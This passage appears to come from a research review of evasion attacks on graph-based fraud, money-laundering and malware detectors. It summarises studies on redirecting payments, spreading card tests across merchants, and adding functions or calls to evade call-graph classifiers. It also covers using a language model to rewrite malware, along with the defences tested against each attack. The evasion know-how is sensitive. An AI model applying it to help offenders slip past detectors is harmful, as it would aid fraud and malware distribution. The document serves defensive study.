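For money laundering, *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025) describes a system that looks for suspicious groups across several banks, because a chain of transfers may pass through several of them and each bank sees only its own part. The system uses personalised PageRank to help compliance staff understand why it flagged a group.

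### Card thieves and launderers control different payments

Card fraud and money laundering both appear in payment graphs, but an attack that is practical for a launderer may be impossible for a card thief.

| | Card fraud | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the offender controls | New payments with the stolen card | Outgoing transfers, often between two of the offender's own accounts |
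| Payments the offender can't change | The owner's earlier payments | Honest customers' payments, including those that arrive in the offender's accounts |
| Time to decide | Milliseconds, with some chance of reversing the payment later | Long enough for staff to review an alert |
| Who supplies the labels | Cardholders and fraud experts | Bank staff who dismiss alerts or report them to the authorities |

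Labels for card fraud are more reliable than labels for money laundering, because cardholders usually know whether they made a payment, while a laundering report records only the bank's suspicion. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025) notes that authorities generally give banks little feedback on the design of the banks' monitoring systems. A classifier trained on laundering reports learns what the bank's staff find suspicious, and laundering that never raised an alert is labelled honest in its training data.

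The small payments that criminals make to test stolen cards are hard to label. Stripe says card networks provide no labels for card testing, so it had to develop its own before it could train a model on individual payments. A cardholder may never notice a test for a few cents, and a failed test takes no money.

### Rings, chains and fans

Launderers move money through several accounts to hide where it came from, and this produces recognisable patterns. In a fan-out, one account pays many others, and in a fan-in, many accounts pay one. In a scatter-gather, one account splits money among several intermediaries, which then pay it into a single other account. In a cycle, the money returns to the account where it started.

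A computer can count short cycles directly. Let $A$ be a table with a 1 wherever one account has paid another and a 0 elsewhere. The number of cycles with three accounts is then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(A^3)}{3}$$

The numerator counts every three-payment route that returns to its starting account. This counts each cycle three times, once from each account, so the total is divided by three. If X pays Y, Y pays Z and Z pays X, the result is 1. Redirecting one payment, so that Z pays a fourth account instead, breaks the cycle and reduces the result to 0.

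Legitimate payments can also form cycles, since friends pay each other back and companies buy from their own customers. Longer cycles are especially weak evidence of laundering in a busy graph. In artificial graphs that Heijmans and colleagues used, 34% of accounts belonged to a cycle of three and 77% to a cycle of six.

In one study, researchers trained a GNN to recognise 11 structural patterns, including cycles and scatter-gathers, in a graph with 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. An attacker who could redirect 10% of all payments lowered the average PR-AUC from 99% to 80%. For cycles of five or six accounts, PR-AUC fell from nearly perfect to below 60%. Scatter-gathers were much harder to hide, probably because they have several routes, while a cycle has only one.

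Adding a small penalty for changing the number of two- and three-account cycles, which a bank could monitor, weakened the attack by less than one percentage point. The attacker could largely preserve these counts and still mislead the GNN. A bank could also monitor other statistics, but an attacker who knew which ones could try to preserve those too.

### Redirecting laundered money

The pattern experiment lets the attacker redirect strangers' payments, which no launderer can do. In their main test on laundering data, Heijmans and colleagues therefore let the attacker change only illicit transfers. The attacker could send such a transfer to a different criminal account but could not change its sender, amount or time, and could not add or remove payments.

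Under these rules, a launderer can't directly acquire honest neighbours the way reviewer A did by reviewing the lamp. The launderer can only gain an advantage by rearranging payments among criminals, for example by choosing recipients that also do a lot of ordinary business.

The data come from an IBM simulation of bank payments, so it is known exactly which transfers are illicit. One dataset has about 515,000 accounts and 5.1 million payments, of which 0.10% are illicit. The other has about 706,000 accounts and 6.9 million payments, of which 0.05% are illicit. The GNN was trained on earlier payments and tested on later ones.

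PR-AUC fell by less than 5% when the attacker redirected up to 5% of the illicit transfers, and by up to 20% when the attacker redirected 50%. In the first dataset, 5% is about 80 transfers and 50% is about 800. The falls in PR-AUC are relative, so a 20% fall would reduce a PR-AUC of 0.60 to 0.48. The table compares the main test with two others.

| What the attacker could redirect | Fall in PR-AUC, planned changes | Fall in PR-AUC, random changes |
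|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% of illicit transfers, among criminal accounts | Up to 20% | Much smaller |
| The same, against a second type of GNN | About 3% on one dataset, 24% on the other | 2% and 4% |
| 10% of all payments, to any account | 39% to 70% | 19% to 64% |

The last row shows that assuming an unrealistic attacker can give misleading results. In the first dataset, 10% of all payments in the test period is about 86,000, more than 50 times the number of illicit payments. With that much freedom, even random changes did serious damage.

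Adversarial training largely restored performance in the main test. Heijmans and colleagues continued training the GNN on graphs in which an attacker had redirected 20% of the illicit transfers. Even when the attacker later redirected 50%, its PR-AUC fell only about as much as the undefended GNN's did under random changes. On unaltered data, adversarial training changed PR-AUC by at most 1.3 percentage points.

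The defence was less worthwhile against the unrestricted attacker. It lowered PR-AUC on unaltered data by 2.0 to 6.5 points, and on two of four datasets it made the detector worse whenever the attacker redirected at most 2% of payments. A bank that trains its detector against changes no launderer could make may therefore weaken it for no benefit.

Even the restricted attacker is much stronger than a real launderer. This is a white-box attack, so the attacker knows the GNN's parameters, the whole payment graph and every illicit transfer in it. The attacker can also use every criminal account in the simulation, as though all the launderers worked together. The first dataset has 6,357 of these accounts, some of which are not used for crime until the test period. A real gang would have fewer accounts and would have to guess how the bank's detector worked.

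The rules also allow an account to pass on money it never received. If Z pays another account instead of X, X's later payments stay the same. A real launderer would have to change those payments too, and still get the money to the right person. Because of these advantages, the one-fifth fall in PR-AUC is better read as a sign that this type of GNN is vulnerable than as an estimate of what launderers could achieve. PR-AUC also measures how well the detector ranks all payments, so a bank can't use the fall to work out how many illicit transfers would escape detection.

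### Pushing an alert down the list

Bank staff can't review every alert, so a launderer may benefit from a lower score even if the detector still labels the account suspicious. Suppose staff can review 200 accounts a day, starting with the highest scores, and 150 accounts score above 90% while another 400 score between 60% and 90%. Staff would review an account at 99% that day, but an account at 60% would rank around 550th and might never get a review.

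*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that change a GNN's confidence without changing its predicted label. It gives the hypothetical example of a fraudster whose score drops from 99% to 60%. The experiments used graphs of scientific citations, co-authors, products bought together and Reddit posts, but no payment data.

They measured the damage by expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. If a classifier is 80% confident about 100 cases and correct in 60 of them, the gap is 0.2. For a classifier with $K$ possible labels, they calculate that the worst attack of this kind, which makes it as unsure as possible, produces an error of

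$$\text{accuracy} - \frac{1}{K}$$

At 95% accuracy, this measure is 0.45 for a detector that chooses between fraudulent and honest, and 0.85 for a classifier with ten labels. The fraud detector is less exposed by this measure because its confidence can't fall below 50% without changing the label.

The attacker in the experiments knew the GNN's internals and could change only the target's own links. Across 100 targets, the attack lowered the GNN's confidence by 0.36 on average without changing any labels. Random changes to the same kind of links lowered it by 0.24. If payment graphs behave like the ones in the test, an offender might therefore get about two-thirds of the effect by changing links at random.

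For a bank, calibration error is also an imperfect measure of the harm. If an attack lowered every suspicious account's score by the same amount, the error would rise but the alerts would stay in the same order. Dang and colleagues don't report how many targets would rank too low to be reviewed if staff could handle only a limited number of cases. Their attacker also avoids changing labels so that developers won't notice a loss of accuracy. A single launderer has no such reason to avoid changing labels and would prefer to be labelled honest.

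### Card testing in large merchants' traffic

Real offenders spread their activity to avoid notice, and card testing is the best evidence of this. Stripe tracked a wave of card testing from February to August 2022, and at the peak it was blocking more than 20 million attempts a day. A burst of small payments at one shop is easy to spot, so Stripe added dozens of limits on how many requests it would accept in a short time. These limits blocked nearly 40 million attempts that year.

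Visa reports that criminals now spread tests across merchants around the world, with too few at each one to trigger such limits. Some add cards to customer accounts at large online shops, which can reveal whether the cards are valid. *Fighting card enumeration fraud*, a white paper from the payment technology company FIS, similarly reports that attacks since 2020 have involved thousands of merchants, internet addresses and devices. Both companies sell fraud protection, so they have an interest in describing the threat as serious, but they also see payments that outsiders can't.

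Spreading tests this way leaves each merchant and device with fewer suspicious links in the payment graph, and the links to large merchants are mixed in with millions of honest ones. According to Visa and FIS, criminals do this to stay below limits on the rate of payments. Neither describes criminals trying to fool a graph classifier, although the same behaviour would make fraud harder for a classifier to detect.

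The attacker's advantage shrinks when the defender can see many merchants at once. Suppose a group tests 10,000 cards at 1,000 merchants. Each merchant sees only ten unremarkable payments, but a card network can search all 10,000 for common features. In American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam*, David Mattei, an adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, says the newer card-testing detectors come from companies with this wider view.

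Stripe's figures suggest that attackers successfully hid in large merchants' traffic for some time. Stripe says its new model raised the detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64%, and The Cognitive Revolution gives the same increase as a rise from 59% to 97%. If those figures are right, the earlier models missed about two in five of these attacks. The true detection rate may be lower than 97%, because Stripe can count only the attacks it eventually identified.

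Criminals have continued testing cards despite better detection. Visa says in *The new fraud risk hiding in plain sight* that it blocked 13% more large-scale attacks in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier. The increase could reflect more attempts, better blocking or both.

### Do launderers know the alert thresholds?

Launderers have adapted to a public rule before. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and by the mid-1980s criminals were splitting larger sums to stay below that amount. Congress outlawed the practice, known as smurfing or structuring, in 1986. Banks now also set their own secret alert thresholds, but a dishonest employee could reveal them.

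Jensen and colleagues looked for signs of such a leak at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. If launderers knew a threshold, there should be unusually many transactions just below it and unusually few above it. The researchers divided transactions into bands by size and fitted a smooth curve to the bands further from the threshold. They then calculated

$$\zeta = \sum_{\text{just below}} (n_i - \hat n_i) + \sum_{\text{above}} (\hat n_i - n_i)$$

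where $n_i$ is the actual share of transactions in band $i$ and $\hat n_i$ is the share the curve predicts. A clearly positive $\zeta$ suggests smurfing.

The researchers tested about 50,000 transactions of one type and 250,000 of another, all from 2019, and found no evidence of smurfing. In simulations, their method always detected smurfing that affected 0.5% of transactions. When smurfing affected 0.1%, the method detected it in the larger dataset with two of three settings, and never in the smaller one.

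The test may have been less sensitive on the real data. For the smaller dataset, one estimate of $\zeta$ was −3.2%, which means the curve fitted the real transactions poorly. In the simulation with the same settings, smurfing at the 0.5% level raised $\zeta$ by only about 1.5 percentage points. Smurfing on that scale could therefore have occurred in the real data without making $\zeta$ positive.

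Jensen and colleagues also compared transaction sizes before and after the bank stopped using one of the thresholds, and found no significant change. But they had only a month or two of data for each period. At the 2019 rate of about 4,000 transactions a month, a one-month comparison would reliably detect only a shift of about three percentage points or more, so this second test rules out widespread smurfing but not a small amount.

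Neither test would detect launderers who keep every payment far below the threshold, since the method assumes they stay close to it. The study also covers only two types of transaction at one bank and does not examine a graph classifier. Heijmans and colleagues cite it for the claim that criminals often structure their transactions to evade detection. The study describes that practice, but its data showed no sign that launderers knew the bank's secret thresholds.

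Smurfing, which splits a large transfer into smaller ones that each fall under a threshold, can make laundering easier for a graph classifier to detect. Splitting one transfer into ten adds nine edges to the graph. If the launderer uses ten different accounts to hide the repetition, the transfers form a fan-out or a fan-in, one of the patterns that laundering detectors look for.

### Why the public record is so thin

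There appears to be no publicly documented case of an offender manipulating links to fool a graph-based card-fraud detector. Even simulations are scarce. The closest is probably Dai and colleagues' experiment on an online retailer's transactions, in which the attacker could delete links that no card thief would control. In *Safeguarding Fraud Detection from Attacks*, Wu, Liu and colleagues present their GNN as a defence against financial fraudsters, but they tested it on medical insurance and Amazon data.

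Researchers have more often attacked card-fraud classifiers that treat each payment as a separate row in a table. They have shown that small changes to a row can make a classifier mislabel it, and that changes designed for one type of model can also work against another. These experiments are easier to run because public tables of card payments exist. A widely used one, which the Université Libre de Bruxelles helped to release, has 284,807 payments by European cardholders, 492 of them fraudulent. To protect privacy, it replaces most of the original information with scrambled numbers and leaves out card and merchant identities.

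Nobody can build a payment graph from that table because it doesn't show which payments share a card or a shop. Its scrambled numbers also make it hard to tell whether an attack is realisable, because a researcher who changes one slightly can't tell what a thief would have to buy, or where, to produce the same change.

Secrecy explains much of the difference. Xiang and colleagues found no public card-fraud dataset with the mix of labelled and unlabelled payments they needed, so they had to get one from their partners. Jensen and colleagues withheld the thresholds, the transaction types and even graphs of the real data, in case criminals could work out what the bank monitors. A bank that discovered an attack on its detector would have similar reasons to keep quiet, and customers' privacy would make the evidence hard to publish.

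But the lack of published cases could also mean that such attacks are rare. Thieves have easier options, such as getting another card, and they can spread payments over many merchants without knowing that a graph classifier exists. A successful attack might also look like any other missed fraud, so the bank might not recognise it. We therefore can't infer how common these attacks are from the lack of published cases.

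Banks could publish more without helping criminals. Jensen and colleagues released their code and results without revealing any thresholds, and other banks could run the same test on their own transactions. For a graph classifier, a bank could similarly report how much the detection rate falls when a simulated offender redirects a realistic number of payments, while keeping the graph and the model private.

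## Malware and spyware: the structure of the program itself

A launderer has to move money to add a link to a payment graph. A malware author can add one by writing a line of code, and nobody else has to take part, as long as the program still does its job. (Symantec's file-reputation graphs, which link files to the computers that hold them, give the author much less control.)

### A five-function app as two kinds of graph

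Suppose the spying app described earlier has a fifth function, *load picture*, which *draw menu* calls. *Start* still calls *draw menu* and *read contacts*, and *read contacts* still calls *send message*, so the function call graph has five nodes and four directed edges. *Send message* belongs to the phone's operating system, and the malware author wrote the other four functions.

A control-flow graph shows the inside of one function. *Read contacts* might have four blocks of instructions. The first block checks whether the app has permission to open the address book. If so, the next block copies the contacts and calls *send message*. Otherwise, a different block records an error. Both blocks lead to a final block that ends the function, so the graph has four nodes and four edges. The app has four control-flow graphs, one for each function its author wrote.

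A detector can use the name *send message* to identify what the function does, because the malware author can't change that name. The author can give their own functions any name, so detectors usually examine the instructions and calls in those functions instead.

### What detectors read from the graphs

One approach is to look for pieces of graph found in known malware. In *Structural Detection of Android Malware using Embedded Call Graphs*, Gascon, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2013) labelled each function according to which of 15 kinds of instruction it contains. They combined each label with those of the function's direct neighbours and counted how often each combination occurred in an app. A classifier then learned which combinations were typical of malware. In tests on 12,158 malicious and 135,792 benign apps, it caught 89% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1% of the benign apps. Three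 earlier methods, which relied mainly on the permissions an app requests, caught between 10% and 50% at the same false-alarm rate.

One of the malicious apps had only 24 functions and secretly sent text messages to premium-rate numbers. The classifier gave the most weight, 0.61, to the function that sent them, and the next highest was 0.34.

MalScan, a detector from 2019, measures how central certain system functions are in the call graph. Song, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *FCGHunter*, explain that it uses a list of 21,986 sensitive functions and several measures of centrality. The simplest is

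$$\text{degree centrality} = \frac{\text{number of functions linked to this one}}{\text{number of other functions in the program}}$$

In the five-function app, *send message* has a degree centrality of 1/4, or 0.25. Harmonic centrality also includes more distant functions, by averaging one divided by the distance to every other function. If we ignore the direction of the calls, *send message* scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 0.52. *MalGuard* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to Python packages.

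A GNN can learn its own summary of the graph. *MalGraph* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is a malware detector for Windows programs that works at two levels. One GNN turns each function's control-flow graph into a list of numbers, and another combines these lists along the edges of the function call graph. When set to wrongly flag 0.1% of benign programs, MalGraph caught 96.5% of malware. With only one of the two levels, it caught about 60%.

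Accuracy figures for Android detectors may be too high, because older collections contain many copies of the same app under different names (Hossain, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *Better Call Graphs*). A classifier can do well on such data just by recognising a copy of an app from its training set. The behaviour of legitimate apps also changes. Sending a phone's SIM card details over the network used to be a good sign of malware, but legitimate apps now do it for two-factor authentication.

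### Why structure looked harder to disguise than bytes

A small change to a program's source code can reorder many instructions in the compiled file without changing the calls between functions. A malware author can add random bytes to the end of a file to fool a detector that reads raw bytes, but those bytes don't change the graph. Ling and colleagues therefore expected a graph-based detector to be harder to fool.

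One test of MalGraph used an attack adapted from a 2020 competition, which changed Windows files in various ways without affecting what the programs do. With up to 50 attempts per program and detectors set to allow 1% false alarms, the attack's success rate was 86.5% against a raw-byte detector but only 9.2% against MalGraph. Allowing only 0.1% false alarms makes a detector easier to evade, and the success rate against MalGraph rose to 24.1% at that setting.

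But the same attack succeeded 93% of the time against MAGIC, a GNN that reads only control-flow graphs, so using a graph wasn't enough by itself to stop it. The attack also wasn't designed to change call graphs, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who targets them directly.

### The altered program must still work

Let $m$ be the original malware, $m^*$ the altered version and $f$ the detector. The attacker needs

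$$f(m^*) = \text{benign} \qquad \text{and} \qquad m^* \sim m$$

where $\sim$ means that the two programs do the same thing. No general procedure can decide this for every pair of programs. Researchers therefore stick to changes that should be harmless by design, or run both versions and compare them.

Many experiments change only the numbers that a detector calculates from a program. An experimenter can change *send message*'s centrality from 0.25 to 0.10 in a table, but no five-function program has that value, because each link adds 0.25. The program would need 11 functions, and the extra six would change its other measurements too. An attack is realisable only if a single working program produces all the new numbers.

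Adding structure is easier than removing it because extra functions that do nothing and extra calls that never run leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Five extra functions elsewhere in the app would lower *send message*'s degree centrality from 0.25 to 0.11. Deleting the call from *read contacts* to *send message* would stop the theft. The attacker could instead put another function between the two, which replaces one edge with two, or merge *read contacts* into *start*, which removes a node but leaves *start* calling *send message*. Either way, the graph still has a path from the code that reads the contacts to the code that sends them.

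Detectors can't just ignore calls that never run, because no method can always work out in advance which calls a program will make. Call graphs therefore usually include calls that might never happen. Gascon and colleagues acknowledge that this helps the attacker.

### Attacks on Android detectors

In *Structural Attack against Graph Based Android Malware Detection*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) published what they describe as the first structural attack on these detectors. In *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) introduced BagAmmo, which assumes much less access to the detector. Song and colleagues then tested a new attack, FCGHunter, on 40 detectors made by combining eight ways of describing a call graph with five types of classifier.

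| Attack | Access assumed | What changes in the graph | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2021 | Mainly gradients, so white-box | Functions and calls added, removed or re-routed | Over 90% on numerical descriptions, and up to 100% on real apps in most cases |
| BagAmmo, 2023 | Black-box, without the detector's scores | Calls added that never run | Over 99.9% on average, against three types of detector |
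| FCGHunter, 2025 | White-box | Functions and calls added, removed or re-routed | 87.9% on average, against 40 detectors |

The older attacks did much worse when Song and colleagues repeated them. BagAmmo's success rate averaged 43% across the 40 detectors, even with white-box access. Part of the drop comes from testing it on detectors it wasn't designed for, but it also succeeded only 53% to 81% of the time against simple classifiers using two of its original graph descriptions. The 2021 attack's success rate never exceeded 18%. Song and colleagues discussed the differences with the original researchers and suggest that the choice of apps, models and graph-extraction software may explain them.

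Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *RGDroid*, measured yet another success rate, 78%, for the 2021 attack against MalScan, using the original code. These results vary so widely that a single success rate is weak evidence of how an attack would do against a different detector or set of apps.

In Song and colleagues' tests, random changes succeeded 29% of the time on average, and about 60% of the time against several of the simpler detectors. A malware author might therefore have some success without calculating gradients, although the random attack could make up to 100 attempts and check the result each time.

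The amount of added structure varied widely between classifiers. FCGHunter enlarged the graph by less than 1% on average against a simple neural network that used harmonic centrality. Against a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, it sometimes had to add more than ten times as many functions and calls as the original app had. Some unusually large cases pushed up these averages. A defender can't measure the growth directly without a copy of the original app, but a program made up mostly of unused code might still look odd.

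Song and colleagues also submitted altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many commercial scanners. The apps' detection scores fell by more than 28%. The changes can therefore affect products that attackers face, though those products may not use call graphs. Rebuilding an app also changes its file, and that alone could defeat a scanner that looks for exact copies of known malware.

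### Ignoring calls between unrelated parts

RGDroid is a defence against these attacks. It divides an app's call graph into communities, which are groups of functions with many calls among themselves, and ignores calls between communities. It keeps all calls to system functions, which show what the app can do.

In the five-function app, *draw menu* and *load picture* might form one community and *read contacts* and *send message* another. If the app's author adds calls from *read contacts* to the menu code to make it look more ordinary, RGDroid ignores them. Li, Hu and colleagues examined 200 apps altered by a gradient-based attack and found that nearly 80% of the added calls ran between communities.

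RGDroid divides the graph in three different ways and uses the most suspicious of the three results, so an attacker has to fool all three. The 2021 attack had a success rate of 51% against the same GNN with no division, 17% with a single division and 6% with all three. On unaltered apps, the defence lowered the F score only slightly, from 96.3% to 96.1%.

The test attackers could make up to 500 changes per app, but they altered only the numerical graphs and did not rebuild the apps. Li, Hu and colleagues note that this overstates what a real attacker could do, because some altered apps can't be repackaged and others won't run. But none of their four attacks was designed to merge the harmful and harmless parts of an app into one community, an obvious response to this defence. FCGHunter appeared later, so we can't infer from the low success rate how RGDroid would do against it.

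### Added functions in Windows malware

Compiled Windows programs are harder to modify safely than Android apps. *PhantomCall* (2026) presents an attack that adds functions that run but don't affect the rest of the program. The attacker has black-box access to the detector and sees both its verdict and its score.

The researchers attacked three detectors using malware collected in 2025. MalConv reads raw bytes, MalGraph reads both kinds of program graph, and SAFE+GNN reads only the function call graph, with a summary of each function's instructions. The table shows success rates for the best version of the attack, and the percentages at the top are the detectors' false-alarm rates before the attack.

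| Detector | Success at 0.1% | Success at 1% | Altered programs that kept their behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 100% | 99.5% | 86–87% |
| MalGraph | 96.8% | 96.9% | 90–93% |
| SAFE+GNN | 97.4% | 85.0% | 94–97% |

MalGraph resisted more than 90% of the 2020 competition attacks at the 1% setting, but only about 3% of PhantomCall's. The use of different malware in the two studies is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The earlier result mainly showed that MalGraph could withstand attacks that barely changed the call graph.

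The attack usually succeeded against MalConv and MalGraph by changing the program around a single existing call, and the typical file grew by less than half a percent. SAFE+GNN required thousands of added functions, and the typical file grew by 5% at the stricter setting and 16.5% at the looser one.

Evading SAFE+GNN takes so many added functions because it averages over all of a program's functions. Added functions dilute the suspicious ones, as honest neighbours did for reviewer A, but a handful would hardly change the average in a program with thousands.

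MalGraph instead summarises a program by taking the highest value of each number across its functions, so added functions can't dilute the summary in the same way. But it also averages over each function's neighbours, and added functions can change those averages by becoming new neighbours. They can also raise numbers that the classifier treats as signs of a harmless program. Either effect could explain why a few additions are enough.

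The researchers repeated the attack without adding functions, changing only the control flow inside existing ones. Its success rate fell from 97.4% to 0.9% against SAFE+GNN, but by only 7 to 10 percentage points against MalGraph, because MalGraph also uses the control-flow graphs that the reduced attack still changed.

### How well the defences work

The researchers continued training each detector on programs that PhantomCall had altered, a method called adversarial fine-tuning. At the 1% setting, this cut the success rate against SAFE+GNN from 85% to 26%. The rate fell only to 81% against MalConv and 83% against MalGraph, though attacks on those two then had to change two to three times as many calls and took longer to succeed.

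The tests also included simple checks for traces that the attack leaves in a file. A check for executable code outside the file's usual section caught every altered program but also flagged 9.5% of benign ones. Flagging any program that failed at least one of three checks raised the false alarm rate to 17.4%.

Another check looked for extra code made up entirely of functions that call nothing else. It caught 99.9% of the altered programs and wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign ones. The attacker can evade it by adding calls between the extra functions, which lowers the detection rate to 10.5%.

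However, those added calls make the attack less effective. At the 1% setting, they reduced its success against SAFE+GNN from 85% to 51%, possibly because the linked functions formed a recognisable group. If the check also catches 10.5% of these programs, about 45% would get past both the check and the detector. The check would therefore cut the attacker's success by nearly half, even after the attacker adapts to it, with very few false alarms. It helps much less for MalGraph, where the same calculation suggests about 80% would get past both.

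### Malware that a language model rewrites

A malware author can also ask a language model to rewrite each function while keeping its purpose. In *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring*, Tran, Dahle and colleagues (2026) tested this on a GNN that identifies an app's malware family from its call graph and a summary of each function's code. The GNN was right about 95% of the time on ordinary test apps, but 34% of the time on 100 rewritten apps whose originals were not in its training data.

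The rewriting did not change the calls between functions, so it fooled the GNN by altering its summaries of the code. Detectors that use only call graphs may resist rewriting well, but adding detailed descriptions of the functions may make them more vulnerable.

Tran and colleagues' defence uses a language model to create extra training examples. The best version reorganises small groups of functions that strongly influence the GNN's decision. It raised accuracy on the rewritten apps to 44%, which still leaves more than half of them mislabelled.

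These results don't measure how much malware would escape detection, because an app that the GNN assigns to the wrong malware family is still labelled as malware. Tran and colleagues also did not compile or run the rewritten code, so some of it may not work. They used a small language model for the rewriting, and a stronger one might produce working code more often or more varied versions.

### Running the program in isolation

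A sandbox is an isolated computer where analysts can run a suspicious program without risk to other machines. It records what the program does, so calls that never run don't appear in the record. It can also reveal code that the program downloads or decrypts after it starts, which a detector that only reads the file may miss.

The PhantomCall researchers used a sandbox to check whether their altered malware still worked. They ran each original program twice and the altered version once, and recorded the sequence of Windows functions that each run called. They then calculated

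$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{edits needed to turn one sequence into the other}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

If the original makes 97 calls and the altered version makes the same calls plus three others, the distance is 3/100, or 0.03. Malware doesn't always behave the same way from one run to the next, so the researchers ran each original twice and measured the distance between the two runs. An altered program passed if its distance from the original was below the 99.5th percentile of those distances. Of 1,706 altered programs, 147 failed, some because they behaved differently and others because they made too few calls to compare.

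The limit is fairly generous because it comes from all the malware together, so a program that normally behaves the same way every time could change noticeably and still pass. Even so, the result suggests that most of the altered programs did what the originals did. If the tested programs are typical, about 90% of the malware that MalGraph originally caught would evade it and keep working at the 1% setting.

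The same result is encouraging for defenders. If an altered program calls nearly the same Windows functions in the same order, a detector that reads this sequence has almost the same evidence as before. To fool it, an attacker must change what the program does while it runs, which makes it harder to preserve the malware's purpose.

Ling and colleagues say that sandboxes are less widely used because they take more time and computing power. *PhantomCall* cites more than 450,000 new malicious files a day. Running each one for two minutes would keep 625 machines busy around the clock, even without any benign files. Malware can also wait before doing anything harmful, or stay inactive if it detects a sandbox.

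A security company could use the structural checks to decide which programs to run in a sandbox. The check that flagged 9.5% of benign programs is too inaccurate to justify blocking every program it flags, but the company could use it to avoid running the other 90.5% of benign programs. It would still select every program altered by PhantomCall, though another attack might not leave the same trace.

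### How real malware hides its structure

Malware authors make code hard to read for many reasons, such as defeating scanners that look for known files, slowing down human analysts or stopping rivals from copying their work. This obfuscation can change a program's graph even if the author knows nothing about graph classifiers.

FinFisher, spyware that its maker sold to governments, is a well-documented example of deliberately disguised program structure. In 2018, Microsoft analysed it and found unnecessary jumps throughout the code, which complicate a control-flow graph, and a custom virtual machine that concealed the program's real instructions. Microsoft's analysts described the jumps as a way to confuse the software that people use to take programs apart, so the disguise was apparently aimed at human analysis rather than graph classifiers.

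Some Android malware hides most of its call graph by encrypting its code or loading it only when the app runs. Li, Hu and colleagues examined the malicious apps that RGDroid missed and found that 9% had call graphs with fewer than 25 functions for this reason. Hiding the code probably helped these apps evade RGDroid, but it would hinder almost any detector that reads code without running it.

Other malware has an ordinary-looking graph because it is part of a real app. Gascon and colleagues describe a family called FakeInstaller, whose authors often added malicious code to copies of popular apps. The malicious functions then make up a small part of a large and mostly harmless graph. The authors had a simpler reason to do this, which was to persuade people to install the app. (Some malware authors may buy favourable reviews for the same reason.)

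*HomDroid* (2021) identified 3,358 malicious apps whose harmful and normal parts used many of the same sensitive system functions. This overlap makes the two parts harder to tell apart, much as a hired reviewer's ordinary reviews hide the paid ones. But a messaging app needs to read contacts and send messages anyway, so the overlap doesn't show that anyone planned it.

Li, Hu and colleagues examined a game that spied on its users but did little to hide its structure. It collected numbers that identify the phone and its SIM card and sent them to an address chosen by the developer, and RGDroid could follow the calls involved. The researchers themselves added fake calls linking this code to the harmless part of the game to simulate an attack.

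General obfuscation may defeat older scanners but can still fail against detectors that learn from program structure. PhantomCall tested two ordinary tools that compress or protect Windows programs, and they got at most 3.76% of the malware past MalConv or MalGraph.

None of these studies documents a malware author who changed a program's graph specifically to fool a graph classifier. The studies weren't designed to find such cases, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that the practice is rare. Gascon and colleagues wrote in 2013 that Android malware rarely used structural obfuscation, but that observation is too old to apply to current malware.

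Intent would also be difficult to prove from the program alone, because legitimate apps often contain unused library functions that look much like functions added as a disguise. Better evidence would be the author's private messages, or a tool that repeatedly alters a program's calls and checks each version against a graph classifier.

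## What a manipulated link costs, and when to ignore the link

Manipulation cost is what an offender spends, in money, time or risk, to add or remove a link. It is separate from informativeness, which is how much the link shifts the odds that a node is fraudulent. A link can predict fraud very well and still have a low manipulation cost.

| Link | Cost of adding it | Cost of removing it | Value as evidence |
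|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a popular product | One more review | Nothing, if the review was only cover | Low, because many honest people review it too |
| Shared use of an aged account | Buying or hijacking an account, or years of ordinary use | Opening a new account for the next review | High when one account writes many fakes |
| Shared verified identity | Another person's help, or a forgery that passes the check | The same, because each new account needs its own identity | High |
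| Call inside one's own program | A line of code | Nothing, unless the harmful part needs the call | Depends on the function |

The twentyfold gap on Dianping between the prices of reviews from top-rated and new accounts gives an idea of the range.

Adding a link can be much harder or easier than removing it. Of the three relations in YelpChi, same-author is the most informative. To add same-author links to genuine reviews, a spammer would need an old account with an honest history, which is hard to get. But the spammer can avoid incriminating links by using a new account for each review. About 82% of the fake reviews in YelpChi already have no same-author neighbour.

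### The trust trap

A detector trained on past data learns how informative each relation was, but the data contain nothing about what it would cost to change. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026), in *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, study what happens when an offender exploits this. They give each relation $r$ a price $c_r^+$ for adding a link and a price $c_r^-$ for removing one. An offender who adds $b_r$ links and removes $k_r$ must stay within a budget $B$:

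$$\sum_r \left(c_r^+ b_r + c_r^- k_r\right) \le B$$

The units are arbitrary, since doubling every price and the budget changes nothing.

They compare each graph detector with a graph-free counterpart, which is the same kind of model trained only on the nodes' own features. Let $\Delta(B)$ be the graph detector's AUC minus its counterpart's under the most damaging attack that the budget allows. The detector is in a trust trap at budget $B$ if

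$$\Delta(0) > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta(B) \le 0$$

Using the links helps on clean data, but under attack the platform would do at least as well without them. The trap threshold is the smallest attack budget at which this happens.

In one of their artificial graphs, the lowest-cost way to reach the threshold is, on average, to cut about 3.2 links to accomplices in an identity relation and add 0.72 links in another relation, at a cost of 2 each. If cutting an identity link costs $c$, the threshold is about $3.2c + 1.45$, which is about 3 when $c$ is 0.5 and 14 when $c$ is 4. Once $c$ passes about 9, the threshold stays at 30.4, because the attacker can do the same damage at lower cost through the other relations.

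The YelpChi costs cover two scenarios. When accounts are cheap, adding a same-author link costs 2 and removing one costs 0.5. When accounts are expensive, adding or removing one costs 25. In both scenarios, a same-month or same-rating link costs 1 to add and 4 to remove. The table shows the AUC of several detectors.

| Detector | No attack | Cheap accounts, budget 2 | Costly accounts, budget 20 |
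|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network without links | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
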